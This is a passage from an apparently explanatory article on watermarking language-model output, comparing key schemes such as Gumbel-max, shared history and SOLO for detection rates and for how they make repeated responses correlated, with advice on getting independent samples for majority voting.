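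The anchors raised the share of marked positions in the GSM8K test from 53% to 68%. The table shows how often each method's detector caught a watermarked response in that test, at a 1% false positive rate. The last column covers 26 combinations of model, task and answer format. A method passed if its majority answer was nearly as accurate as with ordinary sampling and its vote share predicted correctness about as well.

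| Method | Keys to test | Responses detected, GSM8K in JSON | Combinations passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one fixed key | 1 | 51.6% | 1 of 26 |
| 30-layer tournament, one fixed key | 1 | 42.1% | 1 of 26 |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | 1 | 53.5% | 11 of 26 |
| Random key from a pool of 16 | 16 | 29.1% | 16 of 26 |
| Separate key for each response | 10 | 33.1% | 23 of 26 |
| Shared history, four-token context | 1 | 28.6% | 24 of 26 |
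| SOLO | 1 | 37.1% | 26 of 26 |

Separate keys and the shared history both provably make the responses independent, so they failed a few checks only by chance. SOLO passed every check, but that is not evidence that it is more faithful to the model. Its advantage is that it detected significantly more responses than separate keys did in 21 of the 26 combinations, and more than the shared history did in 20.

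Keeping responses independent still makes the watermark substantially harder to detect. SOLO's detector caught 37% of the watermarked maths answers in the table, compared with 52% for a fixed key. The loss is smaller when the contexts are divided among fewer responses. With four responses per request instead of ten, SOLO marked 82% of positions and its detection rate rose to 44.8%.

SOLO's lead over the ordinary shared history mostly disappeared after editing. When the researchers replaced 10% of the tokens at random, SOLO was clearly better in one combination and clearly worse in three. On unedited text in the GSM8K test, an even simpler method, a shared history with an eight-token context, worked slightly better than SOLO and detected 39.9% of responses. After random insertions and deletions, its detection rate fell to 11.7%, compared with 17.6% for SOLO.

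The detection rates also depend on thresholds that the researchers set using unwatermarked answers from the same model and task. A provider may not have such samples for every kind of text. When the thresholds came from a formula instead, the false positive rate for a single key reached 6.8% with SOLO and 2.4% with separate keys, because unwatermarked answers that follow the same template also share contexts. Guo and colleagues tested SOLO only with Gumbel-max sampling, so its detection rate with tournament sampling is unknown.

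### Separate requests and separate users

SOLO and the shared history make responses independent only within a single request, so they don't help if a service returns one response per request. If you send the same prompt in ten separate requests, the sampler starts a new list each time, and the responses are coupled again. The same happens when ten people ask the same question, or when a researcher collects 1,000 stories one call at a time.

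A provider could share the list across all requests, but common phrases would soon stop carrying the watermark, and all the provider's servers would need access to the growing list.

Choosing from a pool of keys for each request helps only up to a point. Suppose there are ten keys, the sampler uses Gumbel-max, and every response reaches the decision through the same context. Two responses then share pseudorandom values one time in ten. By the variance formula, 1,000 responses are worth

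1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 9.9

independent ones. Collecting more can't raise that number above ten, because each key gives only one answer. Mistral's watermark, which picks one of several sets of keys for each request, would have a similar limit.

Changing the key regularly makes responses from different periods independent, but gives a detector more keys to try. A new key every day would mean about 1,000 keys after three years. If the date of a text were unknown, the detector would have to try them all, and its threshold at a 1% false positive rate would rise to about 4.26 standard errors. Detection would then require 3.4 times as much text as it would with a single key.

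Giving each customer a separate key would make different customers' responses independent, but the answers to one customer's repeated questions would still be coupled. Separate keys could also help outsiders tell accounts apart, as Aremu and colleagues found with green-list keys.

### Why a random note in the prompt is not enough

Users who can't control the sampler might try adding a different random string to each prompt. This changes the model's probabilities only slightly and doesn't affect a seeding context taken from the response.

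Small changes in probability usually don't change the chosen word. Suppose two words are equally likely after one prompt, but a different random string changes their probabilities to 40% and 60%. Independent draws would agree 50% of the time. With Gumbel-max sampling and the same pseudorandom values, the draws would agree at least (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 82% of the time by Guo and colleagues' formula, where 0.1 is the probability that moved from one word to the other.

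The random string sometimes makes two responses diverge early on, but the template's fixed text then brings them back to the same context. On trivia questions in JSON, random strings reduced the share of questions with ten identical responses from 99% to 42%. The majority answer's share of the votes predicted correctness better than under a fixed key, with an AUROC of 69% instead of 50%, but still well below the 85% without a watermark. The accuracy of the majority answer didn't improve.

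Leaving the start of each response unmarked has the same weakness. The vLLM software has an option that also switches off the watermark at contexts that overlap the prompt, including those at the start of the response. This restored normal variety in short trivia answers. But in JSON, 91% of questions still got ten identical responses, probably because the first few tokens of the format are the same every time.

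### What users can do

Varying the words the model writes immediately before its answer is more effective, ideally with each lead-in used only once. The varied words must fall within the seeding context, so they should be as close to the answer as possible.

It's better to avoid fixed templates where independence matters. You can let the model answer in its own words and use a separate program to extract the answer. If your software requires JSON, you could send separate requests and ask for a different random number just before each answer, for example at the end of the field's name. It helps if the sampler switches the watermark off for copied text, because you want ordinary randomness here. Guo and colleagues didn't test the random-number approach, and it works only if the number falls within the seeding context.

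For a one-word answer, token probabilities can replace repeated sampling if the provider returns them and calculates them before applying the watermark. A single request then shows whether the model gives "Mara" a probability of 52% or 97%. You may need to add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, such as "Yes" and "yes". If the model reasons before it answers, the probabilities apply only to that line of reasoning, so you still need several responses with different reasoning.

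Changing the temperature or switching platforms does not reliably avoid the watermark. Anthropic says that text from supported Claude models also carries the watermark when the models are used through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

Anyone who publishes results based on repeated responses should report that the output was watermarked and how many different lead-ins they used. The total number of responses can be misleading on its own, as in the "Mara" example, where 320 responses were equivalent to only about ten independent ones.
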